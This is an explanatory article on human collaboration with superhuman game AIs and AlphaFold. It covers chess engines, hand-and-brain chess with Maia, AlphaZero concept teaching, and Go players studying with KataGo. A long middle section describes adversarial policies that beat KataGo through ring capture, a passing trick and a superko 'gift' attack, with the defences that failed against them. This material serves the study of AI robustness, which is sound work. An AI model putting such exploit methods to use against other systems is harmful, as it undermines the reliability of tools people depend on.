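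A cleaner test would enter an unattended engine in the same tournament, on the same hardware. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, recommends comparing the human, the machine and the team wherever possible. It separates augmentation, where the machine improves the human's results, from synergy, where the team beats both of its members. Correspondence players clearly get augmentation. The finals provide no evidence of synergy, and whatever the humans add is too small to win games. A player who overrides the engine also puts a nearly certain draw at risk, so the player needs a reason as specific as Edwards's blockade.

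### Choosing roles with an unfamiliar partner

Correspondence players have had years to learn what their engines are good at. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) watched people try to work this out during a single game. The game was hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner (the "brain") names a type of piece and the other (the "hand") chooses a move with it. The roles are normally fixed, but here the human could choose a role on every turn.

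The 21 participants had online ratings from 400 to 2200. Their partner was Maia, set to play like a club player rated 1500, but they knew only that it was an AI. After practising on four positions, each participant played a full game against a computer opponent of about their strength. They won 13 games, drew four and lost four. They switched roles 405 times over 1,167 moves.

Players made worse moves just after switching, losing an average of 79 hundredths of a pawn by Stockfish's measure, compared with 60 on other turns. After allowing for differences between players, the researchers estimate that switching was associated with a 29% larger loss. Nobody assigned roles at random, so this doesn't prove that switching caused the mistakes. Players may have switched when they were already struggling. The positions before a switch were not significantly more critical by the researchers' measure,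 but a position can feel difficult without being critical.

The interviews show why the choice was hard. One participant began restricting the AI's options after an early move lost a knight. Another couldn't tell how good its moves were, and kept relying on it because it might be calculating further ahead. That assumption is usually sensible with Stockfish but much less safe with a 1500-rated partner. Two participants came to suspect the AI was playing badly on purpose.

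Some players tested their partner on easy moves. One played as the hand to see whether the AI would pick a piece that was under attack and needed to move. Such a test can expose a weak partner quickly and with little effort, but it is much less useful for judging a superhuman one, which will pass nearly every test the human knows how to grade. Knowing the partner's strength in advance would help more. Yang, in *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, expects that someone paired with Stockfish would let it choose the piece almost every time.

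### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A player who understands why a stronger engine prefers a move doesn't have to take it on trust. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to give grandmasters that understanding. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers searched its network for ideas that human players don't use.

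They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes when it processes a position. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that its search had rejected. If *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations *t* moves into the two lines, they looked for the *v* that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to the end of the line.

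The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present throughout the preferred line as in the rejected one. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, sets most of those entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

Many of the directions found this way were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples. They also required that patterns from AlphaZero's games describe each concept better than patterns from human games do.

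Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved puzzles based on those concepts, saw AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
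| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king, which makes up for the time the detour seems to waste. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

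The improvement is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves, though the researchers think players at this level are less likely to do that.

The study tells us more about learning from a stronger partner than about when to follow one. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move when commenting on the final puzzles and then chose something else. They had learned to see the idea but not to rely on it, perhaps because familiar strategies felt safer. The scoring rule always counted this as a mistake because it defined AlphaZero's move as correct. Testing whether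 the grandmasters could tell good advice from bad would have required positions in which AlphaZero was wrong.

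## Go: how professionals came to study with programs they cannot beat

Chess engines improved gradually, so players had years to get used to them. In Go, the best humans fell hopelessly behind in little more than a year, and the programs' moves contradicted much of what professionals had learned.

### The game

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, and each player tries to surround more empty points, or territory, than the other. The empty points directly next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, then removes it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and dead if its owner can't save it. After the game, players remove dead stones,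 which count for the opponent, so the death of a large group usually decides the result.

The surest way for a group to live is to enclose two separate empty spaces, or eyes. In this top left corner, X is Black and O is White:

```
.  X  .  X  O
X  X  X  X  O
O  O  O  O  O
```

White has surrounded the black group, but to capture it would have to fill both of its eyes, which are its only remaining liberties. A white stone in either eye would have no liberties, and most rules forbid such a move unless it captures something. So White cannot fill either eye, and the group is alive. If Black had only one eye, White could fill it and capture the group.

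### From AlphaGo to KataGo

In March 2016 a Google DeepMind program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. According to Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would have played AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. DeepMind's engineers found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes about his reply and went on to lose the game.

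Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, describes how this move, his 78th, led AlphaGo into a series of elementary mistakes, after which it resigned. AlphaGo was clearly better than Lee on average, but it still went badly wrong in one position during the match that became its most famous victory.

The Chinese champion Ke Jie lost 3–0 to a newer version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". But that version was also far from perfect. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* notes that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, beat it 89–11 a few months later. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, AlphaGo Zero's rating reached 5,185, while no human has passed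 3,900. As in chess, the programs' ratings come from games against other programs.

DeepMind never let professionals study with AlphaGo at home. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) dates the first public program they could use this way, Leela (not the chess engine of that name), to February 2017. South Korean professionals now mostly use KataGo, a free program by David Wu. MIT Technology Review interviewed several of them for an article reposted by Griffin (2026) in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, opens KataGo every morning and spends most of his waking hours on it before a match.

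### What the player sees

KataGo's neural network estimates which moves are promising, who will win, by how many points, and who will own each point of the board. A search then adds possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition is a visit, and the search spends most of its visits on the moves that look best. The win rate for a move is roughly the average of the network's estimates for the positions visited after it. An invented display might look like this:

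| Move | Visits | Win rate | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 52% | +0.2 points |
| B | 500 | 50% | 0.0 points |
| C | 20 | 41% | −0.9 points |

A blue spot on the board would mark move A. The estimate for move C is less reliable because it depends on only 20 visits. A screenshot in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* also has a graph of the win rate over the game, a map of which player is likely to own each area, and a heatmap of promising moves.

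The expected lead is useful because a win rate can hide mistakes. A two-point lead means little in the opening but almost guarantees a win near the end. AlphaGo was trained only to maximize its chance of winning, so it would give up points when safely ahead. A professional studying one of those moves couldn't easily tell whether it was the best move or merely good enough. KataGo's lead estimate shows how many points such a move loses.

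A player can't learn from these numbers why a move is good. A player who doubts the blue spot can try another move and see how KataGo answers, much as chess players do, and Shin rearranges the stones on the screen to do this. But KataGo answers only with more moves, which may lead to a position the player finds just as hard to judge. Kim Chae-young, one of the top women in Go, said that the intuition she had built up over the years "turned out to be wrong". She now tries to develop a feeling for the program's moves more than to reason through each one.

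KataGo has also changed how much Kim trusts other people. Top male players used to seem invincible to her because she couldn't tell how strong they were. Now that she has analysed their games with AI, she knows they make mistakes too.

### Did professionals improve?

The largest study, published by Minkyu Shin and colleagues in the journal PNAS in 2023, covers more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move actually played and after the program's preferred move, which took 58 billion simulated positions. They rated a decision as better when the gap between the two estimates was smaller. They found that decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions.

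Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared 749,190 moves from before and after the public release of a strong program. After the release, players made fewer and smaller errors, and they improved most in the early part of the game. The review *Computers and chess masters* puts the average gain at over half a percentage point of win rate within a year, levelling off at two points in less than two years. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the programs caused the improvement, but the larger gains among younger players and in countries with more exposure to AI make it likely.

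The same review describes a natural experiment by Minkyu Shin and colleagues. Players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't simply come with time, although soldiers presumably also had less time for any kind of study.

The harder problem is using a program to judge whether players have improved. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) argues that only a superhuman program can detect improvement in expert play, because a program at human level couldn't recognise the better moves. That is reasonable, but a player who memorises the program's moves then scores well without understanding them. Copying the program's mistakes also counts as good play, as it does in the puzzles based on AlphaZero's chess. Such mistakes are probably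 small in ordinary openings, but KataGo is not a perfect judge. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites an attack that beats it in more than 97% of games even when KataGo uses some search.

TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player who regularly reviews games with AI, thinks the PNAS data show only a minimal effect on human performance (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, 2025). Two percentage points per move could add up to a large advantage over an opponent who hadn't studied with AI. But if both players have learned the same opening, neither gains an advantage from it, and their results can't show whether they have become stronger in the rest of the game.

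Some testimony suggests that they have. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Lee described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo as the difference between heaven and earth. But Lee retired in 2019, and he may have been modest.

### Principles or memorised openings?

Go players have long relied on standard corner sequences, known as joseki, which are supposed to give both sides equal chances. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The most popular pattern of the AI period had almost never appeared before, but soon accounted for 18.7% of the total. The combined share of the four most common patterns, which had been 8–13% for about 15 years, rose to as much as 37%.

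The study also measured concentration by squaring each pattern's share and adding the squares. If *n* patterns were equally common, the sum would be 1/*n*. The sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to professionals going from about 200 equally common patterns to about 20.

This is consistent with the finding that players made more new moves, because they abandoned the old patterns for new ones and then mostly settled on the same new ones. A move can also be new to professional play even if the player didn't invent it.

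The change was greatest among the strongest players. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those started by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think the best players are better at working out why a pattern is good and how to continue, which the program doesn't explain. The best players may also spend more time memorising, and the percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

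Players now spend less of their time on the standard patterns and more on later stages, where they can't prepare the moves in advance. This suggests that memorisation is important, as do the larger gains early in the game. According to Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, top players can imitate the moves but haven't yet worked out the general principles behind them.

Kim's "gut feeling" may be between a principle and a memorised line. A player who has seen thousands of KataGo's choices might recognise a good move in an unfamiliar position without being able to explain it, as experts in many fields do. To test this, researchers would need to look at move quality after a game leaves the lines both players know. Nicholas Tomlin, who has looked for Go concepts inside AlphaGo Zero, thinks players have learned only a small part of what they could from such programs, and the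 chess experiment by Schut and colleagues suggests one way to learn more.

### Choosing a move the player can handle

As in chess, the program's best move can be the wrong one for a person to play. In the invented display, A is 0.2 points better than B. Suppose A starts a fight in which the player has a one in five chance of making an eight-point mistake that KataGo would avoid. Against an opponent who makes no such mistakes, A is then about 1.4 points worse than B for this player (0.2 − 0.2 × 8 = −1.4). KataGo's estimates leave out this risk because, like Stockfish's, they are based on the program playing both sides.

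In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He took Black and started with two extra stones on the board. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns. Two stones are worth 18 or 19 points, according to an interview by Lantz in *go lives*. The program FineArt gives professionals the same two-stone head start in casual online games and still wins about 90% of them.

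Shin lost the first game. 羊城晚报 reports that he said the third move was completely unexpected and made all his preparation useless. He avoided mistakes in the opening, but his lead gradually shrank. A slight error on move 90 then forced him to try to kill a white group in the centre. The attack failed and he lost a large group of his own.

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes this as the first official win over KataGo by a professional. Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. According to *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (technews, 2026), which summarises a report by KED Global, Shin said that he had started by copying the AI's style, but this led to the fierce fighting in which he lost, and he came to think it more important to play in his own way.

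In the third game he avoided a corner opening to which he expected KataGo to reply symmetrically. He then played quietly, secured territory and stayed out of large fights. His lead shrank from 18.5 points at one stage to 11.5 at the end, but his win rate stayed at 99% until late in the game. His lead was large enough for him to give up some points in exchange for positions he knew how to play.

For most professionals, 99% would be far too high. FineArt's record suggests that they would usually lose to a top program even with a lead of about that size, at least at a faster pace. Shin also lost ground to KataGo, giving back roughly 14 points of his head start in the second game and seven in the third, but he only needed to lose points slowly enough to finish ahead. His change of style is a plausible explanation for the improvement, though three games are too few to confirm it.

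## Go: the cyclic attack that lets amateurs beat superhuman programs

Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to win his match against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, gave a bot that runs on KataGo a nine-stone head start and still beat it. According to *Human games*, a collection of game records from Pelrine's research team, a top player with a nine-stone head start would win practically every game against any human or machine.

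Pelrine is a far weaker player than Shin. He won because he knew how to lead KataGo into a kind of position it misjudges. He had learned this by studying the games of another program, which his team had trained only to beat KataGo.

### Training an adversary

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so both sides improved together. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) instead trained another program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. Because the frozen copy never learned from its defeats, a trick that worked once would keep working, and the adversary could get better at it.

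The adversary could also predict its opponent's moves well. A Go program normally predicts its opponent's replies as if the opponent chose moves the same way it does. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to choose moves at KataGo's turns. The researchers let it run that network on any position but not inspect its internals, which is less access than anyone who downloads KataGo has.

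An adversary that starts from random play would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and might learn very little. So the researchers first trained it against early versions, which KataGo's developers publish, and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Later opponents also searched more, up to 131,072 visits a move.

The first weakness this revealed was almost a technicality. A Go player may pass, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the rules KataGo was using, a computer then scores the board as it stands, without removing dead stones (those that cannot avoid capture). The adversary left dead stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too and won, because KataGo got no points for the areas containing those stones. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search.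 But when the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same adversary.

They then trained a new adversary against the patched version, and this one found something much harder to fix.

### How KataGo loses a ring

The new adversary first makes a small group that can live in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring.

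This simplified diagram shows the end of the process. KataGo is White (O), and the adversary is Black (X). Suppose Black's outer stones are safe and block every way out.

```
X  X  X  X  .  X  X  X  X
X  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  X
X  O  X  X  X  X  X  O  X
.  O  X  .  X  .  X  O  X
X  O  X  X  X  X  X  O  X
X  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  X
X  X  X  X  X  X  .  X  X
```

Black's inner group has two eyes, so White can't capture it. White's ring has no eyes and only three liberties, at the three gaps in Black's outer wall. Black can fill them one by one and capture all 20 stones. Playing in a gap doesn't help White, because it uses up one of the ring's own liberties. The capture is worth about 40 points, 20 for the stones and 20 for the space they occupied, which is more than twice Shin's head start.

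If the inner group were dead, White could capture it and use the space to make eyes for the ring, so the adversary needs an inner group that can live or at least outlast the ring.

In a real game, KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring before it gets this far. It could connect the ring to a living group, make eyes, or capture some of the stones outside. It plays elsewhere because it evaluates the ring as safe. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. KataGo's 99% estimates may be well calibrated over ordinary games, but they were badly wrong in these positions.

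### How often it works

With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary beat it at that setting in 97.3% of 1,000 games.

More search helped KataGo only a little. With 10 million visits per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to a little over 80%. Searching 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, which makes it impractical for analysing a whole game.

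The adversary's training took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training computation lowered the share to about 10%.

The adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice player, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The test was slightly unfair because the adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. Wang's team doubts that a better model would have let the adversary win, because it also did badly against some early versions of KataGo.

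The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played before. These percentages are low, but a program that loses to a novice would normally never beat either one.

Pelrine did much better by adapting the idea to each opponent. Without computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server. He also captured the ring in the fifteenth, but the bot was far enough ahead to win anyway. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000. Others have since carried out the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

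### Why a ring confuses the network

The forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* quotes an explanation proposed by David Wu, KataGo's developer. To judge whether a group is safe, a program must work out how many eyes and liberties the group has. Wu thinks the network learns something roughly equivalent to starting at one stone, following the group in every direction, and adding up eyes and liberties until the group ends.

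Because a ring doesn't end, the count keeps going round it, adding the same liberties each time. The ring in the diagram has three liberties, but four laps would bring the count to 12, enough to win many races against neighbouring groups. Wu calls this account an oversimplification.

According to Wu, the shortcut works on more than 99.9% of positions from natural games. Even when it miscounts, the group is often alive for other reasons. KataGo's training therefore did little to favor a more complicated method that can handle loops.

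Some evidence from inside the network fits this account. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with a nearly identical one in which one changed stone broke the ring. The network's internal activations were fairly similar up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places at the 26th. When they compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on such positions, they found differences in the same places. This suggests that the closed loop is what matters, though it doesn't show that the network counts liberties repeatedly around the ring.

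KataGo can look ahead to the capture, but its search may not correct the mistake because the network also guides the search. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion on a Go server's forum, one player explains that KataGo considers dozens of moves all over the board, which leaves few visits for each. When the network rates the position as an easy win, nearly every move looks good, and the one that saves the ring doesn't stand out. Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate for a similar reason.

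The weakness was already partly known. A couple of years earlier, Wu had tested several programs on ring-shaped groups and found that the programs often misjudged them. The tests included "two-headed dragons", rare groups that live only because they form a loop. Wu describes the new part as a program that deliberately played for such positions. Although people had used KataGo heavily since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

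### Three attempts to fix it

In the same forum discussion, a player asked whether the programs' weakness to the cyclic attack was like the weaknesses of image classifiers, for which there is almost no good defence. People had reason to hope that Go would be easier to defend, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and a person can explain the danger to a beginner in a few minutes.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The table compares its main results with those of Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's, including the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the attacker started from.

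| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (June 2022 network) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None (June 2022 network) | Original ring | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions (Dec 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions (Dec 2023) | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
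| Hand-picked positions (Dec 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-picked positions in which the attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

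Progress was slow at first. A contributor to the players' thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* expected an early retrained version to be "probably still quite exploitable", because the network would have to learn the final capture first and then work backwards to the moves that led to it. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, however, KataGo, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary.

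But the network had learned to beat that adversary, and the researchers trained the adversary for about 1,150 more processor-days. It then won 47% of games against the same network, still by capturing a ring. Wu later added positions from newer attacks to KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that beat the updated network, with longer and larger rings than before.

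The attack on the May 2024 network did better at 65,536 visits than the attack on the December 2023 network, even though the later network had received more of this training. The two attackers were different, so KataGo had not necessarily got worse. But the result shows that a low win rate for one attacker is weak evidence of safety, because the next attacker may be better.

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that didn't involve rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two of its stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. But the adversary has arranged the stones so that the recapture would break the superko rule, which is part of most Go rulesets and forbids recreating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo can't retake the stone, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

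KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids, and the gift wouldn't help KataGo even if the rule didn't exist. The network may have learned to ignore the rule because it so rarely affects the best move. The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman. It won much less often when KataGo searched more, probably because the mistake plays out within a few moves and a longer search can find it.

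**Repeated attack and defence.** For the second defence, the researchers trained a KataGo network against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this nine times. In each round, 18% of the network's practice games were against the latest adversary.

With a modest amount of search, each network beat the adversaries it had already met, but the next adversary could usually beat it. All the adversaries used rings, which varied in size, location and the stones inside them. A person would hardly notice these differences and could defend against every ring in the same way, but the networks didn't carry over what they had learned from one ring to the next.

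The final network was harder to beat in some respects. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits. The training may also have weakened the network's ordinary play, since it lost 66% of its games to the version of KataGo it had started from.

Tseng and colleagues think this approach might eventually work with many more attacks. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

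The third defence was to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a version of the network behind chatbots that is designed for images. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which combine each point on the board with its neighbours, layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. A transformer can relate distant points directly.

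The resulting program played at roughly the level of top professionals when it used 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. An adversary with further training won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

So convolution is not the whole cause. However, the transformer had received less than 2% as much training as KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would learn to handle rings. The attack also took substantial compute relative to the defender's training (last row of the table), although the additional training alone took less than the defender's.

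Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, which all these programs share. If a program wrongly rates a ring as safe, its opponent in practice games makes the same mistake and doesn't attack the ring, so the capture that would correct the error rarely happens.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a company that analyses games for Go players, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. It gives no results for rings, and stronger play in ordinary fights isn't good evidence about how the networks handle them, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when it lost to the first adversary. The newest official network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't establish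 how vulnerable the 2026 networks are.

### Are Go programs superhuman?

Some people concluded from these games that Go programs had never been superhuman. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs: strong human players beat the strongest AIs* makes this argument in its title. If a program is superhuman only when people can't beat it, Pelrine's results are enough to show that these programs weren't.

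The alternative is to call the programs superhuman except against someone looking for their weakness. Without the cyclic attack, even Shin needs a head start against them. Pelrine needed another program to show him the weakness, and his method would fail against a competent human.

Part of this is a dispute about a word. A single rating can't describe what happened, because ratings put all players in one order. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats Tony Wang, and Tony Wang beats the adversary. If *r* is a player's rating, and the higher-rated player wins more often, this would require

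*r*(adversary) > *r*(KataGo) > *r*(Wang) > *r*(adversary),

which is impossible. KataGo's rating still predicts its results against people who play normally, but it doesn't predict the result against someone who plays to produce a ring.

Tseng and colleagues use a stricter standard. They call a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game at which an ordinary player could take over and reliably get a much better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the player steps in, so the player only has to find the right moves. KataGo is superhuman on average, but it clearly fails this test because an amateur who took over during one of the known attacks could defend against it virtually every time.

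The remaining question is how many flaws KataGo has. The same post describes two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone could always train a new adversary, however many the developers fixed.

The later experiments count against the first possibility, because every defence failed against a new attacker and the gift attack had nothing to do with rings. But they don't establish the second. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The gift and passing tricks worked much less well when the program searched more or followed a simple rule, and some defences forced attackers to use more resources. The evidence fits one large weakness that is very hard to fix, plus some smaller ones, better than it fits an endless supply of unrelated mistakes.

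KataGo can make this error even when nobody is trying to trick it. The error depends on the arrangement of the stones, so a ring that forms by accident can produce the same false evaluation. This is rare, but it can happen in an ordinary game that a player is reviewing.

### What players learned

The main lesson for players was to be suspicious when a large group closes on itself around enemy stones. KataGo's estimate of whether such a group is alive may be badly wrong, and so may its win rate for the whole game.

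A person can see the danger quickly because the ring is obvious on the board. They count each liberty once, check for eyes, and notice that the stones outside have cut off every escape. This doesn't require a professional's reading ability, but players do have to set aside a habit described in 羊城晚报, which is to assume that an AI has a reply ready whenever it leaves an unsettled group alone. That assumption is usually correct, but when the group is a ring, KataGo may have missed the threat.

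Even a weak player has good grounds to override KataGo here. A player who can recognise a ring of stones has only a few cases to consider, and in those their own count may well be more reliable than KataGo's evaluation.

To check KataGo's evaluation, a player can place the attacker's stones one at a time, let KataGo answer, and watch whether the win rate collapses as the ring runs out of liberties. Playing out the capture this way is better than using a second program, because other strong programs share the weakness.

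As players online found new kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, its developer added them to the training positions.

Professionals needed to change little about their everyday study. They use KataGo most heavily for the opening, before anyone has had time to build a large ring. Rings are rare later in the game too, and a human opponent has no reason to aim for one, because the strategy loses to people.

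Newer KataGo networks have trained on many positions with a ring of stones and evaluate some of them correctly, so a player who learned in 2023 to ignore the win rate whenever a ring appears may now be rejecting good advice. Players can check the position themselves by counting liberties, whichever version they use.

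## AlphaFold: a confidence score for every part of a protein

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and gives each part of a shape its own confidence score. A biologist who doubts a prediction can measure the real protein, but that can take months or years, whereas a Go player can check KataGo's evaluation of a ring by counting its liberties in a few seconds. Biologists can use the scores to judge how far to trust the prediction in the meantime.

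A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues once they are part of the chain. Each residue contributes a few atoms to the chain's backbone and has a side chain that sticks out. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program uses a protein's sequence of residues, along with the sequences of related proteins, to predict the position of every atom except the hydrogens. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so residues that change together across many related proteins are probably close in the folded shape. AlphaFold becomes much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

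In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP14, a blind test on proteins whose structures experimenters had recently found but not yet published. With the worst-fitting 5% of each protein excluded, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* notes. DeepMind has since released AlphaFold 3, but most of the published tests concern AlphaFold 2, the version that entered CASP14. AlphaFold 2 also produced the public database of more than 200 million predictions that *Fold or flop* describes.

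### How experimenters find a structure

Grandmasters and Go professionals can compare the program's output with their own judgment. Nobody can work out a protein's detailed shape by looking at its sequence, so structural biologists have to rely on measurements.

In X-ray crystallography, crystallographers grow a crystal containing a huge number of copies of the protein in a regular pattern and fire X-rays at it. The atoms scatter the X-rays into spots on a detector. To calculate where the atoms are, crystallographers need both the strength of the wave behind each spot and its phase, meaning where it is in its cycle of peaks and troughs. The detector records only the strength, so they have to estimate the phases in some other way. They can then calculate an electron density map, which shows where the protein's electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms to it.

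In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers freeze many copies of the protein in a thin layer of ice, image them with an electron microscope, and combine the images into a three-dimensional map. This avoids missing phases, but the map can still be blurred where the protein is flexible.

Researchers deposit their finished models in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive that AlphaFold learned from. These models are imperfect too, because some loops and side chains barely show up in the map and a protein may take a slightly different shape outside the crystal.

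### From lDDT to pLDDT

AlphaFold's confidence score is a prediction of the local distance difference test (lDDT), which measures how well a predicted structure matches an experimental one. Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013) define the test in *lDDT* using distances between atoms. AlphaFold's version uses one backbone atom per residue, the alpha carbon.

For a given residue, take all the others within 15 Å of it in the experimental structure. Compare each of those distances with the same distance in the prediction. If *f*ₜ is the share of distances that the prediction reproduces to within *t* Å, the residue's score is

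lDDT = 100 × (*f*₀.₅ + *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₄) / 4.

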